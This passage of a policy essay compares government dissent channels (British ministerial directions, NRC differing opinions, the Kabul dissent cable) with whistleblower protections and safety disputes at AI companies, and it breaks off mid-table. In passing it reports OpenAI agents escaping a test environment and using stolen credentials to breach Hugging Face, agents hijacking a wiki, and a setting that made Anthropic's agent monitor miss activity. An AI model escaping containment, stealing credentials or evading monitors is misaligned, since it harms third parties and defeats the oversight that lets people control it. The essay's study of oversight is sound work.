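But publishing a direction may do much less harm than a leak, because the letters are formal, the official has followed the rules, and the minister can present the decision as a legitimate political choice. If the harm is only 2 units, the rule provides less leverage than the leak did. The harm probably also shrinks as directions become common. Durrant worried that individual directions would get less scrutiny after the surge in 2020. Northern Ireland has a similar system, and its Audit Office counted 69 directions between January 2020 and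 October 2022. A public accounts committee had yet to examine 14 of them.

The threat also depends on officials being willing to use it. The National Audit Office reported in 2016 that accounting officers appeared to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because they thought it would damage their careers. Civil Service World's *Publish accounting officers’ concerns on risky policies, say MPs* reports that members of Parliament concluded the same year that directions were "not being used effectively as an accountability control".

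Most dissenters cannot use this system, because only an accounting officer can ask for a direction, and only about spending. The 300 Foreign Office staff who objected to British policy on Gaza in 2025 were not senior enough to ask for one, and their complaint was mostly not about public money.

### Objections at the American nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, lets much more junior people object formally. An employee who helps write or review a document can refuse to endorse it, which the NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* calls non-concurrence. The employee's reasons go to the managers who have to approve the document. Employees and contractors who disagree with a position the agency has already adopted can use the Differing Professional Opinion Program, which covers technical, legal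 and policy issues, including administrative ones.

A panel reviews each differing opinion, a senior manager decides, and the objector can appeal. Once the case closes, the objector can ask the agency to publish the file after officials remove anything sensitive. The objector therefore has more say over disclosure than someone who writes a dissent cable, though publication usually comes after the decision.

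The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's dissent process doesn't always prevent leaks. Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a differing opinion in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner could show that the plant would withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. Reporters obtained the opinion in August 2014, while the case was still open. The agency rejected Peck's appeal the next month and released the file, and the plant kept running.

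Slow reviews were an old problem. In 2000 the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* found that only one of the seven offices it examined met the suggested deadlines for the less formal of the agency's two procedures at the time. Reviews under the more formal one, the differing professional opinion, could take years. Staff also had a "strong perception" that filing would harm their careers.

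That perception persisted. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey about non-concurrence in which 75% of participating employees said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting. Without a comparison with similar colleagues who had not objected, the survey can't show how many of those reviews were retaliation. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the agency, cites surveys in which only 15% of staff were willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion and 53% said their colleagues would not raise one through non-concurrence.

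Renee Pedersen, who had managed both programmes for many years, wrote a 100-page study of reprisals that the agency circulated internally in January 2018. After the agency released the study under the Freedom of Information Act, *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) brought it to public attention that July. The agency later revised its directive, partly in response to the study.

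These surveys cover fear and retaliation, so they don't show how often an objection made a plant safer or whether the prospect of publication helped. They suggest that a right to publish isn't enough to make people feel safe. A published file can protect an objector from being openly fired, because that would look terrible, but a manager can still give the person a slightly worse rating or pass them over for promotion.

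### The cable from Kabul

On 13 July 2021, 23 officials at the American embassy in Kabul sent a dissent cable to Washington. President Biden had ordered all American troops to leave Afghanistan by the end of August, and the Taliban were advancing quickly. The Wall Street Journal revealed the cable on 19 August, four days after Kabul fell. According to its report, quoted by McCaul (2023), the signers had warned that Afghan forces would collapse and suggested ways to speed up an evacuation.

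The cable had some effect while it was still secret. Salman Ahmed, who directed the Policy Planning Staff, told House Foreign Affairs Committee investigators that before the cable arrived, his office had done little on Afghanistan and had nobody assigned to it full time (*Interview of Salman Ahmed*, 2024). Afterwards the office began to study what would happen if the Taliban took over, including whether to recognise their government and how to keep fighting terrorism. Ahmed asked for briefings on the talks with the Taliban, and said his own involvement "went up precipitously".

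This is useful evidence that a dissent cable can draw new people into a problem, though Ahmed had an interest in showing that his office took the cable seriously. But planning for relations with a Taliban government was not the same as getting people out faster. On 14 July, the day after the signers sent the cable, the White House announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with Americans, so the cable is unlikely to have prompted the flights.

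Ahmed also told the committee that the Open Forum chair was supposed to clear replies to dissenters, and that the department had abolished the post but had since restored something similar.

### How Congress got to read it

Lawmakers from both parties asked for the cable in August 2021. The committee's Democratic chairman, Gregory Meeks, did not try to compel its release. After Republicans won the House of Representatives, the new chairman, Michael McCaul, subpoenaed Antony Blinken on 28 March 2023 for the cable and the department's reply. The Associated Press' *House GOP to subpoena Blinken over Afghanistan dissent cable* (2023) called the subpoena an "unprecedented effort" to make the department release such documents.

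The State Department first offered a briefing, then summarized the four-page cable in about one page. Holly Holzer, who co-wrote the channel's history, led the briefing on 27 April. According to McCaul, she could not say how many people had signed the cable, and a department lawyer eventually confirmed the number. On 5 May McCaul threatened to have Congress hold Blinken in contempt.

Twelve days later the State Department (2023) offered to let McCaul and Meeks read the cable and the reply at the department, with the signers' names removed, if the committee suspended enforcement of the subpoena. McCaul accepted but kept the subpoena in force and wanted other members to have access too, according to Courthouse News' *Backing off contempt threat, McCaul agrees to view Afghanistan dissent channel*. He read the documents on 23 May. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Reads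 Afghanistan Dissent Channel Cable and State Response* (2023), he said that the dissenters "were right" and that the administration should have listened. Blinken later extended access to the whole committee. Amu TV's *Congressman says dissent cable shows Biden ‘allowed’ Afghanistan to collapse* reports that one Republican member, Darrell Issa, called the department's reply "embarrassing".

### Did sharing the cable betray its authors?

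The American Conservative's *Blinken’s Breach of Faith* argued that nobody who signed the cable had expected Congress to see it, and that Blinken was changing the terms after they had taken the risk. The State Department warned of a "profound chilling effect" on future dissenters. Eric Rubin of AFSA took the same side, telling Government Executive (2023) that useful dissent had to stay "confined to internal discussion within the executive branch".

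McCaul replied that Congress could not investigate the withdrawal if the department under investigation chose which parts of the evidence to summarise. He could point to Thomas Boyatt's memo on Cyprus, which Boyatt complained the department had mixed with "drivel" between his paragraphs before Congress saw it. Ryan Crocker, a former ambassador to Afghanistan, thought Congress should have the Kabul cable without the names. James Jeffrey, a former ambassador to Iraq, thought the department would be more inclined to take dissent cables seriously if Congress and the public might eventually read them.

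McCaul has the better argument about this cable. The department's leaders already knew who had signed it, so showing Congress a version without names added little risk of reprisal. A newspaper had reported the main warning long before, and Kabul had fallen. The complaint about broken promises is harder to answer, because the department had told the signers in its rules who would see their words, and a later Congress might ask for a cable on a policy still in dispute.

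There is no clear sign that the fight over the Kabul cable deterred people from using the channel. In March 2023, after the demand for the cable had become public, Rubin told Federal News Network that the channel was heavily used. Officials wrote several dissents on Gaza that autumn, after members of Congress had read the cable, though people who sign in large groups may be less easily deterred than those who write alone.

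### Publicity that comes later or reaches fewer people

McCaul read the cable 22 months after the embassy staff sent it, far too late to help anyone in Kabul. The prospect of such a review could still influence a leader who is deciding whether to ignore a warning. Suppose the leader thinks there is a probability q that events will prove the memo right, and a probability r that Congress will then obtain it. If exposure would do E units of harm, and nobody would bother with a memo that turned out to be wrong, the expected harm from ignoring the memo is

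q × r × E

With r at 0.5 and E at 10, the leader's penalty for ignoring a warning is 1 unit if the warning has a 20% chance of being right and 4 units if it has an 80% chance. An immediate leak separates strong warnings from weak ones less well, because readers don't yet know whether the memo is right. Delay therefore helps dissenters with strong evidence. It also gives officials some of the privacy that the Federal Reserve's five-year wait provides.

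The weakness is that q is the leader's own estimate. A leader who is confident in the policy will set q close to zero and feel little pressure, even if the memo is excellent. Leaders may also expect to have left office by the time anyone asks. r also depends on politics. The Kabul cable reached Congress only after the opposition had won the House and the policy had failed so visibly that a long investigation was certain. Congress may never issue a subpoena over a bad policy that fails slowly.

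Restricting access to a few lawmakers protects the authors, but everyone else has to trust what those lawmakers say. McCaul and Issa were Republicans investigating a Democratic administration, and the cable was classified, so outsiders could not check their assessment against the text. The British arrangement for confidential directions handles this better in principle, because it gives two committee chairs early access and sets an expected date for publication. It also requires the minister to take responsibility in writing before the department goes ahead, when there is still time to choose a different plan.

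## What outside pressure stands behind safety complaints at AI companies

A British minister who overrules an accounting officer knows that the government will normally publish the order. Managers at an AI company can't predict publicity as easily, because no rule makes them publish an employee's safety objection. Whether outsiders hear of it depends mostly on whom the employee can safely tell.

### Who receives a complaint

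OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Employees can take a concern to a manager, human resources, legal staff, or a 24-hour hotline that accepts anonymous reports. The policy confirms that they may also go to government agencies. It gives them no similar freedom to talk to reporters or outside safety groups, and their confidentiality agreements still apply.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the safeguards its Claude models need as they become more capable. Under the October 2024 version, staff can anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, who updates the board on substantial breaches and overall trends. A complaint about the officer can go to a board member instead. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop people raising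 safety concerns in public. This promise doesn't allow employees to hand over confidential documents.

Google's code of conduct covers Google DeepMind's staff. It directs concerns to a manager, human resources or the ethics and compliance office, and it bans retaliation. The code is general and also covers matters such as bribery and harassment. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

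These procedures work best for an employee who can point to a broken rule. Someone at Anthropic who thought the scaling policy itself was too weak would have no breach to report, and would have to argue the point in meetings or in public.

### What American law protects

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, bars companies that train the largest AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

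Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. The company must show the reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though no officer or director sees a report that accuses them. On paper this is a stronger promise than the Dissent Channel's, because the company has to keep reporting back and the board can't claim it wasn't told.

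But few people can use these protections. SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer with no safety duties may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted.

The law also protects disclosures about danger only when the danger is enormous. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, object to its threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. They are campaigning for a broader federal law and don't mention that the existing law also protects reports that a company has violated it. But they are right that most worries about a product launch would fall far below the threshold.

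An employee who talks to a newspaper or a safety charity has even less protection. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, who says that California's whistleblower laws protect disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to the press or private third parties. He knows of no law that protects disclosures to an outside AI safety organisation, and he thinks there probably shouldn't be one.

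The main legal threat behind a complaint in California is the Attorney General, who can investigate without anything appearing in the press. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report on what employees have disclosed, but only in anonymous and aggregated form. Fines for breaking the act's transparency rules are capped at $1 million per violation, a small sum for the largest developers, so a public investigation would probably worry them more.

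The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect many more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. As of late August Congress had passed neither. The act would protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The amendment would also cover contractors and stop companies from forcing retaliation claims into private arbitration, where the public might never hear of them.

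Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law already uses the same standard for government employees. Most states protect private-sector employees only when they report illegal conduct, though New York is an exception. An employee who warned the government that a lawful test might let a model escape could not be sure of protection. The bill would protect such warnings, but outside the company it covers only reports to the government, so it would do little for someone who leaked a memo to a reporter.

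### When European law lets an employee go public

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting route, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Employees may also go straight to a regulator. The European Commission's AI Office has run a website for anonymous reports since November 2025.

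An employee who has told a regulator may go public if no appropriate action follows within the time limit. An employee may also go public immediately if they have good reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger or that a regulator would not deal with the problem. Unlike the State Department's 1971 instructions, the directive sets out what an employee may do when the first attempt fails. A manager who ignores a well-founded report therefore risks its author going to the newspapers under legal protection.

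But the report has to concern a breach of the law, which again excludes an employee who merely thinks a lawful decision is reckless. Many of the people who build the leading models work in San Francisco, and it is doubtful that they could rely on the directive.

### Google and Project Maven

Employees had publicly pressed AI companies for years before any of these laws existed. In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department use AI to analyse drone video as part of Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". The New York Times published the letter in April 2018, and about a dozen employees reportedly resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons.

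No leaked American dissent memo has succeeded so clearly. But publicity was only part of the pressure on Google, which also had to worry about recruiting engineers and losing those who could easily find work elsewhere. The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million to Google at first, so giving it up cost little, even if the company hoped for larger military contracts later.

Google withdrew the concession in February 2025, when it removed the promise about weapons from its principles. An internal letter had achieved much less the year before. In May 2024 nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees asked the company to end its military contracts. When TIME reported the letter that August, employees said they had still received no meaningful response.

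### A memo to OpenAI's board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo warning that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had shared the memo with colleagues and then, after a serious security incident, with a couple of board members. He said that managers were unhappy he had gone to the board and that human resources gave him a formal warning.

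In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner, the ally in the title, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. The reporters could not establish what the two men had leaked. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had taken part in the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, the previous November.

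Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He also said he was told that the security memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that he was dismissed for raising concerns, including with the board. The memo reached the board without a leak, but there is no public record of what the directors did with it. The dismissal gave later employees a reason to be careful about contacting directors or outside researchers.

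### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

The next month, OpenAI backed down within a week of press coverage. On 17 May 2024 Vox reported that the company required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back employees' equity. By 23 May OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not enforce the agreements.

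Here exposure clearly changed a company's behaviour, and Sayidali and colleagues also credit the media coverage. It helped that OpenAI could make the change without delaying a product or spending anything, and that by its own account it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Defending the terms would have been much more damaging, since every employee with equity could imagine being the next to leave.

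In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use because many of the risks were not yet illegal. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They agreed that employees should use such a process first where it existed, but thought employees should be free to tell the public until it did.

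Seven of the 13 people who signed the letter gave their names. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld theirs, even though the company had just dropped the exit terms. That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to the authorities. OpenAI published the Raising Concerns Policy three months later. The publicity probably helped produce the policy, but it meets only part of the letter's request because it has no independent outside body to receive complaints.

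### Resignations and a firing in early 2026

Several disputes became public in one week of February 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, some with public criticism. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, warned in a two-page public resignation letter that "the world is in peril". An OpenAI researcher said in The New York Times that she had quit over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared could be used to manipulate people.

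The Wall Street Journal also reported that week that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to the radio station KFGO. Sayidali and colleagues add that she had raised concerns about child safety, and that the company fired her in January, within weeks of her objections. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show which explanation is true. Either way, colleagues who shared her objections had to consider whether they could be fired too.

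### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were searching for information they needed for a task.

Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this from a letter by 20 House Democrats, who cite The New York Times. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from them on 31 August.

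The warnings seem to have been sound. On 29 October OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident with new monitors, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. OpenAI improved its monitoring only after an accident that better monitoring might have prevented. The executives may have thought an accident unlikely, and if so, the risk that someone would later publish the warning would hardly have influenced them. There is also no sign that the two employees threatened to go public.

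### Why OpenAI says it fired three researchers

After the breach, OpenAI invited two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its internal records. METR tests whether AI systems could escape human control, and Redwood studies how to keep such systems in check. They had six days to examine the records, and they called their investigation brief. Their report, published in late August, showed how large the attack was and how far the agents had misbehaved. On 12 September, Altman promised to give independent evaluators lasting access much like an employee's.

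Around 1 October, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe the violations. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

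According to press reports, OpenAI checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had switched on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says that the company suspected them of leaking model designs, and that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. OpenAI therefore had good reason to worry about its secrets, whatever the three researchers had done.

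### What the three researchers say

The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. On 8 October they published a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had never knowingly gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. The company was still writing its rules on what to share during the investigation, and they said Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood.

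Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no examples. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch dangerous behaviour. According to the letter, he had checked in with his managers, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He said that in his last call the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations.

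OpenAI told Wang that she had opened an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and that the IT department had failed to remove that access when she asked. When she clicked on a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI responded that all three employees had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

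The conflicting accounts may be closer than they sound, because OpenAI and the researchers could honestly disagree about whether a technical detail was confidential, especially while the rules were changing. If the Signal messages have disappeared, neither side may be able to prove what they contained. OpenAI could still say which rules it thinks the three broke without revealing any secrets. Until it does, its explanation is hard to test. The researchers' belief that it fired them for putting safety first is no easier to test, because it rests on their reading of the company's motives.

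### Did the dismissals discourage disagreement?

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals and the rumours that followed had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They argued that if normal conduct one month could get someone fired the next, employees could only guess what was allowed. Wang wrote more bluntly that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

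OpenAI's leaders rejected this. In an internal memo that the company shared with NPR, a research leader wrote that OpenAI did not fire people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included embedding outside auditors in the company and clearly defining how employees may work with them.

The claim is plausible but unproven, because nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff or a count of complaints before and after the dismissals. The three were in touch with former colleagues and may well have heard this fear from them directly, but they also had an obvious interest in showing that their dismissal had harmed the company. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed a public petition for slower development of the most advanced AI. If a similar petition now drew far fewer names, that would support their claim, though many other things have changed at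 the company since then.

Fear could spread even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Employees know the company fired three safety researchers, but they don't know exactly why. A cautious employee might stop talking to evaluators altogether, even about things the company would be happy to share.

On 1 September The Information reported internal concerns that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model could make it harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking these concerns and said they did not know who had. They said the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Defenders of the Dissent Channel's secrecy make the same complaint about leaks, but these three were trying to change what the company did.

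### How much exposure could now cost a company

OpenAI's leaders faced more outside pressure in late 2026 than when Aschenbrenner wrote his memo. Nolan reports that around the time of the dismissals, California's Attorney General subpoenaed the company about cybersecurity incidents and risks, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan also notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said OpenAI's management must take responsibility for its agents' attacks. An internal warning that executives ignored would be far more damaging during an investigation than at an ordinary time.

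Incidents can become public even when staff stay quiet. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months before independent researchers revealed it. By the start of October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents, and any of them could investigate or talk to the press without an employee's help.

The dismissals brought more attention. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led the letter from the 20 lawmakers, dated 29 October. They asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and wanted to know what the three had disclosed and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising concerns. They requested answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They also asked OpenAI to keep a pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. OpenAI said in November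 that it had paused the training and evaluation of those models only from 20 September to 1 October, so the pause may already have ended when the lawmakers wrote.

Casar's party was in the minority and could only ask. It takes control of Congress in January 2027, when its committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, as McCaul did for the Kabul cable. Managers who receive a safety complaint now have to allow for the possibility of a subpoena, although that will depend on what Congress chooses to pursue.

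Outside auditors could make more difference, because they would learn of problems without a leak or a subpoena. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. One bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies, and two others would rely on independent organisations. Employees could then raise concerns with an auditor as part of their job, which is close to what Korbak says he was doing with METR. Unless the new rules specify what staff may tell an auditor, the company will still decide whether an employee has disclosed too much.

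## How far the government record applies to AI companies

An auditor inside an AI company would give employees someone outside management to talk to. How much that would help depends on why managers act on complaints. If they act because they fear outsiders will find out, a confidential complaint route that ends with the company's own managers is weak. If they act because a frank argument persuades them, leaks will ruin the route, since managers will tell staff less and write less down. If the route mainly calms discontented employees, those who rely on it give up the power to take their complaints elsewhere and get little in return.

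There is a little evidence for each possibility. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like private persuasion. In March 2026, someone from METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for holes in the system that monitors its AI agents. Anthropic fixed one of them, a bug that left some of the agents' activity unmonitored, less than 24 hours after METR found it, and nobody had to leak anything. But the fix was easy to agree to, like the road signs in Panama. METR also published findings from the visit, which Anthropic may have expected.

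*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers well-known whistleblowers in 15 industries. Half made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80% made their last one outside. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) found that in most AI and technology cases the employee complained internally first and went outside after that failed. These findings fit the view that internal complaints lack force, but neither collection would include a complaint that managers quietly acted on.

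Karl Koch, who runs AIWI, wants companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. One benefit, he told Transformer in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, is that employees would learn of their internal options before they considered regulators or the media. Hannah Gurman, who thinks the Dissent Channel exists to keep diplomats away from reporters, would probably see that as a drawback.

### Who reacts when a complaint gets out

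A leaked dissent cable mostly reaches voters and legislators, who seldom punish a president for ignoring diplomats. A leaked safety complaint also reaches customers, investors, regulators and possible recruits, and some of them can hurt the company quickly. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. David Sacks, who chairs the President's science and technology council, responded that the company's planned share offering must wait until someone had investigated the claims, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The demand apparently failed, because by 1 December *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* (Faridi, 2026) gave a Nasdaq ticker symbol for Anthropic. Even so, no leaked dissent cable has threatened a president with a comparable loss.

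Investors could punish a company for delaying a product as well as for ignoring a warning. They may therefore make it riskier for the company to accept a complaint, while also making exposure more damaging.

Staff are probably a more reliable source of pressure, because the companies compete for a small number of researchers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers as leading a rebellion at their own companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter in July and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. By contrast, the roughly 1,000 diplomats who opposed the travel ban were publicly invited to leave. But the employees asked for the ability to control the pace of AI development, which is easier for a company to endorse than a delay to a particular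 product.

### What an employee stands to lose

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that American law generally protects public employees who report wrongdoing better than private ones. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, though some industries, such as railways and food, have their own laws. A diplomat can take a bad evaluation to a grievance board, as Arthur Purcell did. But a good AI researcher can usually find another well-paid job, while the State Department is the only employer for American diplomats.

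A company can also punish a group of critics without firing anyone. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at technology companies in which employees speak out and executives dissolve their team in a reorganisation, saying that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

Pay in shares should make leaks from AI companies less likely, because employees have more money to lose. Sayidali and colleagues point out that employees of privately held AI companies often can't sell their shares except in sales that the company arranges. This gives the company leverage even over people who have resigned. A damaging leak may also reduce the value of the leaker's own shares, while a diplomat's salary stays the same even if a leak embarrasses the Secretary of State.

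A stock market listing should weaken the company's hold, because employees can eventually sell their shares to anyone. It may also bring some legal protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. An Anthropic employee who thought the company had misled investors about a safety risk might therefore have a claim that an employee of an unlisted company would lack. This is an inference from the general law, and no court has tested it on an AI safety complaint.

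Foreign employees of AI companies have even more at stake, because someone on a work visa can lose the right to stay in the country if they are dismissed. Dissent Channel users don't risk deportation, since the channel accepts only US citizens. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the proposed federal law forbid retaliation through a person's immigration status, which the bill's current text does not mention.

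Employees have reason to expect retaliation. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered it, and between 43% and 57% damaged their career prospects. The ranges allow for cases with missing information. These were famous cases, often involving fraud or government secrets, so the rate for ordinary safety complaints could be much lower.

### Few witnesses, quick decisions and dangerous details

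OpenAI and Anthropic are much smaller than the State Department. Perhaps only a dozen people know the details of a particular safety test, so managers can easily guess who wrote an anonymous complaint about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how countries could check each other's compliance with a treaty, describes one remedy. Every employee would visit an inspector for the same length of time, so that a long meeting does not give away a whistleblower. This would be impractical at a company with 100,000 employees, but an evaluator could do it with one safety team.

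AI companies also make decisions much faster than the State Department answers dissent cables. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". Two days later, as Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch (2026) note in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company itself says is harder to monitor. An employee who objected on the day of his statement would have needed an answer within 48 hours.

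Leaks from AI companies can also do a different kind of harm. Most leaked dissent cables argued about publicly known policies. At Anthropic, METR discovered that changing a single setting could make the monitoring system misclassify an agent's activity and overlook it. Publishing this before Anthropic fixed it would have shown readers how to avoid the monitors.

Employees who care about safety would probably be especially unwilling to leak such a thing, so the threat of a leak may be weakest for some of the most serious complaints. No study has tested this, but it follows if employees weigh the public harm from a leak as well as the risk to themselves.

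*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also raises the possibility of letting employees tell an inspector only a very small amount. For example, an employee could report that a containment test had failed without explaining how. An outsider might struggle to tell from that whether the complaint was sound, but would at least know what to ask about.

### A complaint about a product launch

The inequality used earlier for dissent memos can show what an outside recipient adds. All the numbers in this example are invented.

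An employee complains that a model isn't safe enough to release. Delaying the release would cost the company 4 units, and public exposure of an ignored complaint would cost 10. If managers ignore the complaint, the chance of a leak is 10%, which is about right if ten people know of it and each has a 1% chance of leaking it. If managers accept the complaint, the chance is 5%. Accepting it therefore reduces the expected cost of exposure by (10% − 5%) × 10, or 0.5 units. That is far less than the cost of a delay, so the company releases the model.

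Now suppose unresolved complaints go to a regulator. The regulator has a 0.9 chance of hearing about a complaint if managers ignore it and a 0.1 chance if they accept it. Exposure harms the company by only 6 units this time, because a regulator can investigate without telling the public. The threat is worth (0.9 − 0.1) × 6, or 4.8 units, so the company delays.

This result depends on a regulator who acts. If the company expects action on only half the complaints, the expected cost of exposure falls to 3 and the threat to 2.4, so the company goes ahead. It will delay only if it thinks the chance of action is above five in six. The argument itself can make up the difference, though. Suppose that the complaint convinces managers that a delay would bring 2 units of benefit:

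| Who might hear of an ignored complaint | Value of the threat | Threat plus argument | Decision without the argument | Decision with the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The press, through a leak | 0.5 | 2.5 | Release | Release |
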